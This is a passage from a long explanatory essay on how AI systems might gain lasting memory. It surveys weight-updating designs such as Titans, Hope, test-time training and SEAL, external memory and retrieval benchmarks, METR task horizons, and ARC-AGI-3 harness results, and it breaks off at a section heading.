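*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), which Google first posted in December 2024, describes the best-known design. A transformer reads a limited stretch of text at a time, and a small memory network stores what came earlier. Only the memory network's weights keep changing while the system is in use. The news site Transformer compares the memory to a giant notebook that needs far fewer resources than a giant context window.

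In the version that did best on long texts, the system works as follows:

1. It looks up the new stretch of text in the memory and places what comes back in front of that text, where the transformer can read both.
2. It turns each token of the result into a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under that label.
3. The memory network M tries to produce v from k. Its error is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².
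4. The system changes the memory's weights to reduce this error, then moves on to the next stretch.

The rule for the last change is

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the memory's prediction is far off. Behrouz and his co-authors call it "surprise", because people also remember unexpected events better. θ sets how strongly a surprise changes the memory. η is momentum, which lets a surprise keep changing the memory over the following tokens. α is decay, the share of the old memory that fades at each token.

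Suppose the memory is a single number, the percentage by which a garage overcharges. It starts at 0, and the system reads a bill that is 30 percent too high. With a learning rate θ of 0.1, a momentum factor η of 0.5 and a forgetting rate α of 0.01, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 30) = −60, so the memory rises to 6. If the next two tokens cause no surprise, momentum still raises it to 8.9 and then 10.4. Once the momentum fades, the memory loses 1 percent per token and halves every 69 tokens. In the real system, α, η and θ vary from token to token, and the system learns how to set them during ordinary training. It can therefore keep a memory by holding α near zero or clear it by raising α to 1.

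The largest Titans model, with 760 million parameters, averaged 52.5 percent on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 48.6 percent for a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The memory helped most when the model had to find one item hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. On three versions of this test, Titans found the item at least 95 percent of the time, while Mamba2, a rival design that also compresses what it reads, found it 5 percent of the time on the easiest version and never on the others. In a separate test on long texts, the memory network's score fell from 92.7 percent to 85.6 percent without decay and to 87.1 percent without momentum.

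Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans beat GPT-4 at reasoning about facts scattered through very long documents. The comparison gave Titans an advantage, because they had fine-tuned Titans for the task but not GPT-4.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), working outside Google, tried to reproduce the design in *Titans Revisited*. Google had not released its code and its description left several choices open, so they wrote their own version and tested it on news articles, film recommendations and temperature records. The memory consistently helped. On film recommendations, adding it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below the 0.45 of an established transformer-based system. Their texts were at most 512 tokens long, so they did not test the claims about very long documents.

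Di Nepi and colleagues' last experiment is more relevant to an office assistant. They froze the transformer and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes through the material, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and they then slowly got worse. The researchers suggest that the frozen transformer couldn't use what the memory had learned. The models were very weak, guessing about 5 percent of hidden words correctly, so a larger one might do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a developer can add a learning memory to a finished model without changing the rest.

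### Nested Learning and Hope

Titans has one part that changes constantly and another that never changes. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, replace this division with a range of speeds. They argue that an ordinary transformer already has the two extremes. Its attention responds to every new token, while the blocks that hold most of its knowledge stop changing when training ends. Their model, Hope, has a chain of such blocks, and each block ℓ updates its weights once every C_ℓ tokens:

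w_ℓ ← w_ℓ − η × (sum of the gradients over the last C_ℓ tokens)

One block might update every 500 tokens, the next every 5,000 and a third every 50,000. The slower blocks adapt and forget more slowly, much like the slow store in the theory of complementary learning systems, which pairs a fast store with a slow one. If a fast block loses some knowledge, a slower one may still hold it, and because the blocks' starting weights are linked, that knowledge can return to the fast block. Hope puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. The modified memory also generates its own targets and step sizes, so it partly controls how it learns.

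The researchers tested the chain of blocks by converting Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters and training them on a further 15 billion tokens. The converted models then learned to sort customers' messages into categories that were introduced a few at a time, including 77 kinds of banking query. They were more accurate than the unconverted Llama models working from examples in the context window, and more accurate than elastic weight consolidation. In another test, the models studied materials on two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated from both. The unconverted model lost most of the ability it had shown after studying either language alone. Hope with three extra levels of memory translated nearly as well as the unconverted model had after studying each language separately.

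This test comes closer than Google's others to learning on the job, and the result is promising. But the model read both languages in one continuous stretch and was tested on translation immediately afterwards.

The researchers also trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At that size it averaged 58.0 percent on language and reasoning tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a transformer. Removing the chain of blocks, the part of Hope most relevant to lasting memory, lowered the reasoning score in a similar test only from 58.1 to 57.3 percent, but these tests hardly measure memory.

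Hope was much worse than a transformer at finding one entry among many similar ones, a task that insurance offices do all day when they look up claims. In a text of 16,000 tokens, the transformer succeeded 61 percent of the time, Hope 15 percent and Titans without attention 8 percent. A version of Hope that kept full attention also scored 61 percent, so a memory that updates itself while in use seems to work better as an addition to attention than as a replacement.

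Behrouz and colleagues regard catastrophic forgetting as "a natural consequence of compression", since a network of limited size has to lose some old information to store new information. They don't claim to have solved the problem.

### Training on the text being read

Titans trains its memory to link keys with values. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a simpler signal, the one developers use in the first stage of training. As the model reads, it predicts each next token. The text itself supplies the right answer, and the model takes a training step on its error before reading on:

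w_t = w_{t−1} − η∇L_t(w_{t−1})

L_t is the error on the t-th stretch of text. An ordinary model would gain little from a few such steps, because its developers chose its weights to work well without further changes. Here the developers choose the starting weights w₀ to minimise

L₁(w₀) + L₂(w₁) + L₃(w₂) + …

The model is scored on each stretch after it has learned from the earlier ones. Training therefore favours starting weights from which the model learns quickly, which is called meta-learning.

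The experiments used models with up to 3 billion parameters. While reading, a model updates only some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers, and its attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens of text, the model predicted slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times as fast because it didn't have to compare each new token with every earlier one. But full attention remained far better at retrieving a single detail from a long text. Similarly, a person who has read a long insurance file may know what it is about without remembering the policy number.

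### Models that write their own lessons

In the designs described so far, a fixed rule turns each piece of text into a change in the weights. A model could instead learn to choose its own training. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, short for self-adapting language models. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and a program then fine-tunes the model on those notes with LoRA. In a preparatory phase, the researchers test several sets of notes by asking the model questions about the passage without showing it again. They then train the model to write more notes like those that led to good answers.

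A 7-billion-parameter model answered 33.5 percent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47 percent after training on SEAL's notes. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, worked about as well as SEAL's. The result fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that models learn facts better from varied examples than from repetition. SEAL's changes also outlast the session because they go into the model's ordinary weights. But the preparatory phase rewarded only good answers about the current passage, so it did not train the model to preserve what it had learned from earlier ones.

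Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tried to supply that incentive. Their model, also with 7 billion parameters, doesn't write the notes, which come from a model trained with SEAL. It reads a passage and names up to 10 of its 28 layers, and the program fine-tunes only those. In the preparatory phase, the program tries ten such lists for each passage and scores each one by

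reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss on earlier passages

With λ = 1, a list scores 28 if it gives 40 percent accuracy on the new passage but lowers accuracy on the earlier ones by 12 points. The program keeps the best update and moves on to the next passage. After 50 passages, it trains the original model to produce more lists of the kinds that scored well.

The researchers then gave the model 100 new passages in a row, with one update for each and no replay:

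| Method | Correct just after each passage | Correct after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| One update on all passages together | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| SEAL, one passage at a time | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Self-consolidation without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Self-consolidation | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The penalty clearly reduced forgetting. Yet after reading all 100 passages, the model answered only 20.5 percent of questions about them correctly, compared with 28.2 percent for a copy that had never seen them. Its learned choice of layers was barely better for retention than always picking the last ten, though it did help the model learn new passages.

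The comparison may somewhat underrate all the methods, because the fine-tuning itself may have been poor. Even training on every passage at once left the model slightly worse than no training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned statements it couldn't use to answer questions. When SEAL learned one passage after another, it scored 13.7 percent just after each update but almost nothing at the end, which is harder to attribute to poor fine-tuning.

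In a second experiment, the model absorbed a long document piece by piece and then answered a question without seeing it again. For documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it was right 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the original model with the whole document in its context window. For documents twice as long, the figures were 37 and 35.5 percent. These advantages amount to fewer than two questions in the first group, which had only 40 documents, and less than one in the second, which had 20. Ordinary fine-tuning on one piece after another scored 23 percent on the longer documents, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

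The method is also slow to prepare, because each of the ten lists needs its own round of fine-tuning and testing before the model can go on to the next passage.

### How new the ideas are

Researchers have tried giving networks quickly changing weights since the 1980s. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave every connection two weights, a slow-learning one and a fast-learning one that soon faded. After new learning had damaged old associations, rehearsing a few of them with the fast weights helped restore the rest. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to write the weights of another while it was processing a sequence. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues kept training a language model on the text they were testing it on, which is the basic step in end-to-end test-time training.

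The connection to present designs is mathematical as well as historical. Suppose the Titans memory is a plain table of numbers W, without momentum or decay. Its error is then ‖Wk − v‖², and the update becomes

W ← W − 2θ(Wk − v)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. The two-weight network that scored insurance claims learned by the same rule, so the table also loses old memories when new ones have overlapping keys. Titans reduces the problem by using a deeper network and controlling how quickly memories fade, but momentum and decay were already standard in training neural networks.

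The Google researchers accept this. In *Nested Learning* they describe attention, ordinary training and even the algorithms that adjust the weights as versions of one process running at different speeds. In each version, a system compresses what it receives. If that is right, lasting memory may need more levels of familiar learning rather than a different kind of learning. SEAL and self-consolidation also keep the basic learning step, and use reinforcement learning to decide what the model trains on and which layers change.

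These designs therefore look more like missing gears than a secret sauce. The age of their components doesn't settle the matter, though, since the transformer also combined older ideas. Titans relies on a way to calculate the updates for many tokens at once. Without it, training on billions of tokens would have been far too slow. If the combination works at large scale, someone could reasonably call it a new idea.

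There is little evidence on how Hope's advantage over a transformer changes with scale. It grew from 2.2 points at 760 million parameters to 4.7 at 1.3 billion, but the larger models had also trained on more than three times as much text, and two sizes are too few to show a trend. Hope also solved some simple problems that ordinary transformers fail at, such as determining whether a long string contains an even number of ones, as did the much older LSTM. A memory that keeps changing might therefore help with more than remembering. If so, a list of missing ideas should not count memory and this kind of problem-solving separately.

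### Long texts and lasting memory

Most of these experiments measure how well a model handles one long text. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training", because typically nothing the model has learned remains after the memory is cleared. Behrouz and colleagues likewise treat this as a form of learning from the context window, and what is learned disappears with the context.

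After fine-tuning for the task, Hope still answered questions well with 10 million tokens of text. That is about 7.5 million words, or three months of full-time reading at the pace used earlier to estimate an employee's year, so the length of the text is no longer the main difference from an employee's experience. But the task was to combine a few simple facts hidden in irrelevant text, and the researchers acknowledge that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning for it. An employee, by contrast, has to notice what matters without knowing what questions will come up.

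In principle, a company could keep the session going for months by saving the memory's weights every evening and loading them again in the morning. The memory would then have to fade extremely slowly, with an average decay α of no more than about 0.00000007 per token to keep half of a memory over 10 million tokens. Titans learned to set its decay from stretches of only 4,000 tokens, so its training did not reward preserving anything for months. With so little fading, the memory would also fill up, and new keys would increasingly overlap with old ones.

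The designs with the strongest results so far clear their memory at the end of each session, which avoids these problems and undoes any bad update. SEAL and self-consolidation keep their changes but still have the old problem of forgetting. Both lost most of what they had learned within 100 short passages.

The year-long test on a real office's work would also suit these designs, as long as researchers saved the updated weights between sessions and asked about earlier text without showing it to the model again.

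Researchers are still developing these designs. *Decision Titan* (October 2026) applies the Titans memory to agents that learn from recordings of past behaviour.

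## Experiments with memory kept outside the weights

Designs that update a model's weights while it works either clear the changes after each session or gradually overwrite them. A simpler approach is to leave the weights unchanged and let the model read records of its past. If software could always give the model the right records, long-term memory might not need a new learning mechanism.

### How a model can read its past

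The most direct method is to keep everything in the context window. After each exchange, software adds the new text to the record and gives the model the whole record again. This loses nothing until the window is full, but the rereading adds up. If each step adds a tokens, then over n steps the model processes about

a + 2a + 3a + … + na ≈ an²/2

tokens, so a job twice as long costs about four times as much. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOdyssey*, had GPT-5 play a text game for 500 steps this way and measured an average of about 51,900 tokens per step. That makes 26 million tokens in all, for a game whose full record was probably only about 100,000 tokens long. Developers can save and reuse the results of processing unchanged text, which makes rereading much cheaper but doesn't enlarge the window.

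Retrieval keeps the record in a database and copies only a few passages into the window:

1. Software cuts the past text into passages, and a separate network turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its subject.
2. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector q.
3. The software compares q with each passage's vector p by calculating (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
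4. It copies the passages with the highest scores into the window, and the model answers with them in view.

For a question at (1, 0), a passage at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.99 and one at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6. The score measures similarity of subject, not usefulness. A question about a repair estimate will retrieve other repair estimates, perhaps hundreds, ahead of a customer's remark that the garage's owner had just bought a boat, even if the remark would be more useful.

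In note-based systems, the model itself writes down what seems useful during or after a job, and later corrects, merges or deletes entries. Before the next job, software loads the notes into the context window or lets the model search them. Many systems combine notes with retrieval. Mem0, a widely used one, uses a language model to extract short memories from each conversation and update existing ones.

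Some stores also record how memories are connected. In Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, each event is a point in a graph, and links run from earlier events to later ones. The weight of a link between events at times t₁ and t₂ is

exp(−λ|t₁ − t₂|)

If λ were 0.1 per day, the link between two events would have a weight of 0.50 if they were a week apart and about 0.0001 if they were 90 days apart. To answer a question, the software finds the events most similar to the question and takes random walks along the links from there, so it can reach events that share no words with the question. It then ranks the visited events by how often the walks reached them and how well connected they are, and puts the highest-ranked ones in the prompt with their dates.

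With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DYNA answered 71.4 percent of questions about the order of events correctly, compared with 61.9 percent for ordinary retrieval and 54.2 percent for fine-tuning. But the correct event came first in only 21 percent of searches and was among the first ten in 58 percent. Accuracy on early events also fell by 1.7 points as the graph grew, compared with 34.8 points for fine-tuning. DYNA never changed the model's weights, so a store outside the weights can evidently forget too, in the sense that old entries become harder to find among new ones. The paper's abstract gives a far smaller advantage over fine-tuning, about 7 percent, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

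### A year of office work in tokens

How much of an employee's year would fit in a context window? Suppose she works 250 days, reads for three hours a day at 250 words a minute, spends two hours in conversation at 150 words a minute, and writes 3,000 words. At 0.75 words per token, that gives:

| Activity | Words per day | Tokens per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 45,000 | 15 million |
| Conversation | 18,000 | 6 million |
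| Writing | 3,000 | 1 million |
| Total | 66,000 | 22 million |

Several developers offer context windows of about 1 million tokens. The office's record would fill one in 11 working days, and at the end of the year the window could hold less than 5 percent of the record. If the office reserved half the window for summaries of the year's record, the summaries would have to be 44 times shorter than the originals, which would reduce a 440-word letter to ten words. If it instead retrieved 20 passages of 500 tokens for each question, the model would receive 1/2,200 of the year's record at a time.

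Retrieval also costs less than filling the window. Suppose the assistant answers 200 questions a day and the model costs $1 per million tokens read (an illustrative price, with no discount for reused text). Filling the window every time would cost $50,000 a year, while retrieving 10,000 tokens each time would cost $500. The nightly retraining estimated earlier, at $250 to $2,500 a year, falls at the cheaper end of this range, but it covered only 1,250 selected facts, not the whole record.

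The estimate leaves out everything the employee sees on her screen, which software agents have to read as text. For *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected records of agents doing jobs on shopping, forum and office-software websites. The records of a hundred jobs came to about 25 million tokens, more than the employee's whole year of words.

### Remembering conversations

LongMemEval, the best-known test of memory for chatbots, has 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Some ask for a single detail, while others require the assistant to combine several conversations, work out when something happened, or notice that newer information has replaced older. Each conversation history in the standard version is about 115,000 tokens long, according to *RecMem* (2026).

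A history of that length now fits easily in one window, so a system can do well without separate memory. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6 percent with the full history in its window and 65.6 percent with the best memory system tested on it, which was the paper's own. Other published results are higher. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives a range of 68 to 85 percent, and *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) cites a report from the software company Mastra that claims 95 percent.

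These scores are hard to compare because they come from different language models. *Memanto* (2026) mentions analyses suggesting that, as context windows grow, results on such tests depend more on the model's reasoning and less on the design of its memory. A high score is also weaker evidence of experience than it looks, because every answer in LongMemEval is something one of the speakers explicitly said. *Beyond Recall* points out that none of LongMemEval's questions are about how a person tends to reason.

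Newer tests are designed to be closer to real use. *AMemGym* (2026) replaces recorded conversations, which can't react to what an assistant does, with simulated users. It finds weaknesses in retrieval, long context windows and systems that manage their own memory. *UTILMEM* (2026) requires assistants to combine scattered and partly implicit evidence into a useful response, and reports a consistent gap between accessing stored evidence and using it.

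### Becoming an experienced colleague

*LongMemEval-V2* comes much closer to the insurance office. Wu and colleagues tested whether a memory system could make an agent as useful as an experienced coworker on particular websites. They wrote 451 questions about page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps in common procedures, recurring traps, and assumptions that hold on other sites but not on these. Without the records, the best leading model they tried answered only 14 percent of the questions it was given.

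In the main test, each memory system took in the records of 100 or about 500 past jobs. It then received a question and returned up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. The same 9-billion-parameter model wrote every answer from the evidence returned.

| Memory system | Correct after 25 million tokens | Correct after 115 million tokens | Search time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | none |
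| Retrieval of excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Retrieval of excerpts and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26 to 27 seconds |
| Codex searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177 to 186 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108 to 140 seconds |

AgentRunbook-R, one of the researchers' own designs, searches separate stores of page excerpts, events and notes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks through the records as files on a disk in this experiment. AgentRunbook-C is Codex with added instructions, an index and some search tools.

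Codex did far better than ordinary retrieval, although it wasn't designed as a memory system. It could open a file and try another if the first was wrong, whereas ordinary retrieval gets one attempt. Part of its advantage may come from the model, though, since Codex ran on GPT-5.4-mini, while a much smaller model controlled the searches in AgentRunbook-R. All the systems held up fairly well when the history became more than four times as long.

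The researchers also removed parts of AgentRunbook-R to see what each contributed. When they removed the original excerpts and kept only events and notes, its accuracy on questions about page details fell from 66.1 to 28.6 percent on the shorter history. Its accuracy on questions about procedures barely changed. A summary can preserve how to do a job but lose details needed later, and its writer can't know in advance which details those will be.

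In another experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the need to search by giving the 9-billion-parameter model the complete records that contained each answer. It answered correctly 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent when it was given short excerpts around the evidence plus notes. So the model often overlooked evidence in a long text that it could use in a short one, although some of the records were also too long for its context window.

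Codex did best when it received the correct files, scoring 89.7 percent overall. But on recurring traps it scored only 51.7 percent, and the small model with ideal excerpts and notes scored 48.4 percent, so even with perfect retrieval these models would have been wrong about half the time. In these questions, an inexperienced worker sent a message with a screenshot of a problem, and the system had to recognise what was going wrong. This is about as close as the test comes to spotting a troublesome letter.

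### Learning a game by playing it

An agent has to act on its memories as well as answer questions about them. *AgentOdyssey* is a program that generates text games with unfamiliar objects, recipes and rules, which an agent can learn only by playing. For example, enemies may become more dangerous at a certain hour, which the instructions don't mention. The researchers compared several kinds of memory over up to 500 steps in each of six games.

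GPT-5 completed an average of 47.7 percent of the main stages with its whole history in its context window, 30.0 percent with retrieval plus the most recent steps, and 24.1 percent with only the most recent steps. More memory also helped it learn about the game world. In the game Remnant, it correctly answered 32 percent of questions about the rules and places after playing without memory, 50 percent when it could see the last 20 steps, and 71 percent when it could see its whole history.

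Condensed memories did badly. With Mem0, GPT-5 showed no gain in knowledge of Remnant after playing, and it correctly answered only 23 percent of questions about its own past. Plain retrieval, which stored every step in full, raised this to 71 percent. A possible reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that popular memory systems are better suited to conversations than to the noisier records of an agent at work.

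Even the agent that could see its whole history completed only 3 of Remnant's 24 stages, compared with 9 for the human player, although it answered 92 percent of questions about its own past correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model the researchers tried in this game, also fell short of human performance. Agents with the whole history in view still repeated actions that the game had already rejected several times. Most never learned to counter an enemy that followed a fixed pattern. None of them wrote recipes down, although the game allowed it and it would have saved effort later.

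Some of the failures don't concern memory. Agents often ignored objects that had no obvious use yet, and lost sight of the main goal after finishing a smaller one. But they also repeated mistakes despite excellent recall. An agent can have the record of an error in its context window, and describe it correctly when asked, without acting differently.

### The same material in notes and in weights

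A fair comparison has to give one model the same experience in both forms. Zhang, Wen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a simpler game with 17 stages. Some agents kept their experience as text, and others trained a LoRA correction on it as they played:

| How the agent kept its experience | Stages completed | Questions about the world | Questions about its own past |
|---|---|---|---|
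| Whole history in the window | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 1 | 33.6% | 30.4% |
| Most recent steps in the window | 6 | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| Weight updates | 0 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Weight updates and most recent steps | 7 | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers conclude from the last row that weight updates can act as a long-term memory, with the recent steps serving as a short-term one. A lead of one stage, apparently from a single run of each agent, seems like weak evidence for this. The updates also clearly made the model worse at answering questions about the world. It answered 9.1 percent of them correctly before playing and a smaller share after training on its own experience, probably because of catastrophic forgetting.

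The long window did not help this small model, which ended up repeating one action. GPT-5, with the same kind of memory, completed all 17 stages in 192 steps. The value of a record of past events therefore depends heavily on the model using it, and a comparison on a small model may underrate notes. This comparison may also underrate weight updates, because it used plain fine-tuning without replay or any other protection.

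The evidence from long documents is closer to a draw. LongBench v2 consists of 503 difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. When it came out in late 2024, human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 54 percent. Wang and colleagues took the documents for their self-consolidation test from this set, and they also tried giving the model a summary and training it on the whole document at once:

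| What the model had | 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| The whole document in its window | 38.0% | 35.5% |
| A summary by a larger model | 39.3% | 36.0% |
| Training on one piece after another | 36.5% | 23.0% |
| Self-consolidation | 42.3% | 37.0% |
| Training on the whole document at once | 39.5% | 41.5% |

Putting the document in the prompt raised the model's score by only about 6 points, another sign that models underuse long texts. A summary worked just as well, presumably because Kimi K2.6, the much stronger model that wrote it, had already picked out what mattered. Training on the whole document worked best for the longer texts, but that group had only 20 documents, so its lead over reading them amounts to little more than one question. For isolated facts, though, O'Neill and colleagues found that the prompt clearly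 worked better.

No such comparison on a leading model seems to be public, perhaps because the companies that could run one have little reason to publish it.

### A substitute for learning, or only a record

People who think external memory is enough can point to how much it has improved without a new way of learning. *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, objected that a model could not edit, link or delete the entries in its database. Its author expected that getting a model to use other software as a memory would require a major advance in training. Agents now routinely search and rewrite files, and graph stores link their entries. External memory also has practical advantages over changed weights, because an office can inspect a note, correct it, delete it when the law requires, and transfer the whole collection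 to the next model.

Other objections in the essay have held up better. Its author imagines planning for a visit from a cable technician and suddenly recalling that the last one had trouble parking. The question doesn't mention parking, so a search for similar text would just as readily return the last technician's name. A person can remember the parking problem without knowing there is something to look for. The essay also compares retrieval to an assistant reading facts aloud, one word at a time, whenever you need to remember anything. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model on a hundred lessons in a row, likewise note that information outside the weights must be supplied again each time.

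On this view, a file of notes never changes how the model reasons. The traps in *LongMemEval-V2* and the repeated mistakes in *AgentOdyssey* fit this view well.

But text in the window does change how a model processes what follows, so "never" is too strong. In *AgentOdyssey*, only the agent with the full history began to form a pattern for fighting the predictable enemy. The change lasts only while the text stays in the window, so its value depends on whether enough of the right text can be there at the right moment.

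Memory kept outside the weights might be enough for the troublesome letters. Instead of training the model on old letters and their outcomes, the office could load 200 of them into the window and let the model find the pattern. At 500 words each, they would take up about 133,000 tokens, which fits easily in a large window. At the price assumed earlier, this would cost about 13 cents per new letter. To test this approach, the office could train a second copy of the model on the same 200 letters and have both copies predict the outcomes of next month's claims. If the copy with the letters in its window did just as well, the office could keep the examples in a folder and skip the training. But the employee has read thousands of letters, so the office would need to repeat the comparison with far more examples than the window can hold.

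## What AI systems in use achieve with fixed weights

Nearly every AI system on the market relies on fixed weights and records stored outside the network. If human-level work requires lasting learning, these systems should do poorly at any job that depends on accumulated experience.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent has a given chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as

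p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 percent when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent horizon. With h = 16 hours and β = 1, for example, an agent would succeed on 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 94 percent of 1-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people.

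METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. It also measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but did not consider the figures robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

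Developers extended the work agents can do from minutes to days without giving them a way to retain what they learn from doing it. Each new model had new weights, but these were set in training. If tasks beyond a certain length required something that such agents lack, difficulty should jump at that length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found no such jump. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, and beyond that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30. But the tasks could not reveal an obstacle that appears only in tasks that take people a week or a month.

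The measure also leaves out most of the advantage that memory gives people. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the professionals start them with no prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. In the insurance office, this would mean comparing the assistant with the employee on her first day. Six months later she might finish the same work in a quarter of the time, but the horizon would not reflect that improvement.

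A 16-hour task also doesn't need much storage. At the rate estimated earlier for the office employee, two working days produce about 176,000 tokens, which easily fit in a window of 1 million. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, they would reach 11 working days, enough to fill that window, after about ten months. Progress beyond that point would be better evidence that agents can do without lasting learning.

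A lack of learning does show up when an agent fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs the attempts independently, so a sixth attempt can't benefit from the first five, whereas a person who had failed five times would probably try something different.

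### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the coloured-grid puzzles, directly tests whether a system can learn something new while it works. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tried them on about 500 members of the public, who needed roughly ten minutes for each game. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses compared with people.

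ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported very low early scores, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the context window.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry visible notes through a game, and the model decides what to put in them. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record becomes too long, it replaces the record with a condensed version, a step called compaction. The table shows how Astra did at different settings for how much it reasons:

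| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

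OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old text, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

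The weights were identical in both comparisons, so the apparent failure to learn was largely due to the model not keeping what it had just worked out. Software fixed this, so AI did not need a new kind of learning for these games.

The gap doesn't measure the value of memory exactly, though, because the harnesses differ in two ways. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation. This may help explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. It may have written more of its working in the visible notes when it had no private reasoning, but ARC Prize did not test that.

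Some other harnesses apparently work as well. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its harness, compared with an official 30.16 percent.

Astra also learned from very little experience. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning quickly, which was wide in the Frostbite comparison that Lake and his co-authors described. Quick learning therefore seems less likely to need a separate breakthrough than it did in 2017, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

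None of this involves lasting memory. A game takes a person about ten minutes. The test doesn't measure whether the model still knows the rules a week later, or whether playing fifty games makes it better at the fifty-first. ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world.

### Research inside AI companies

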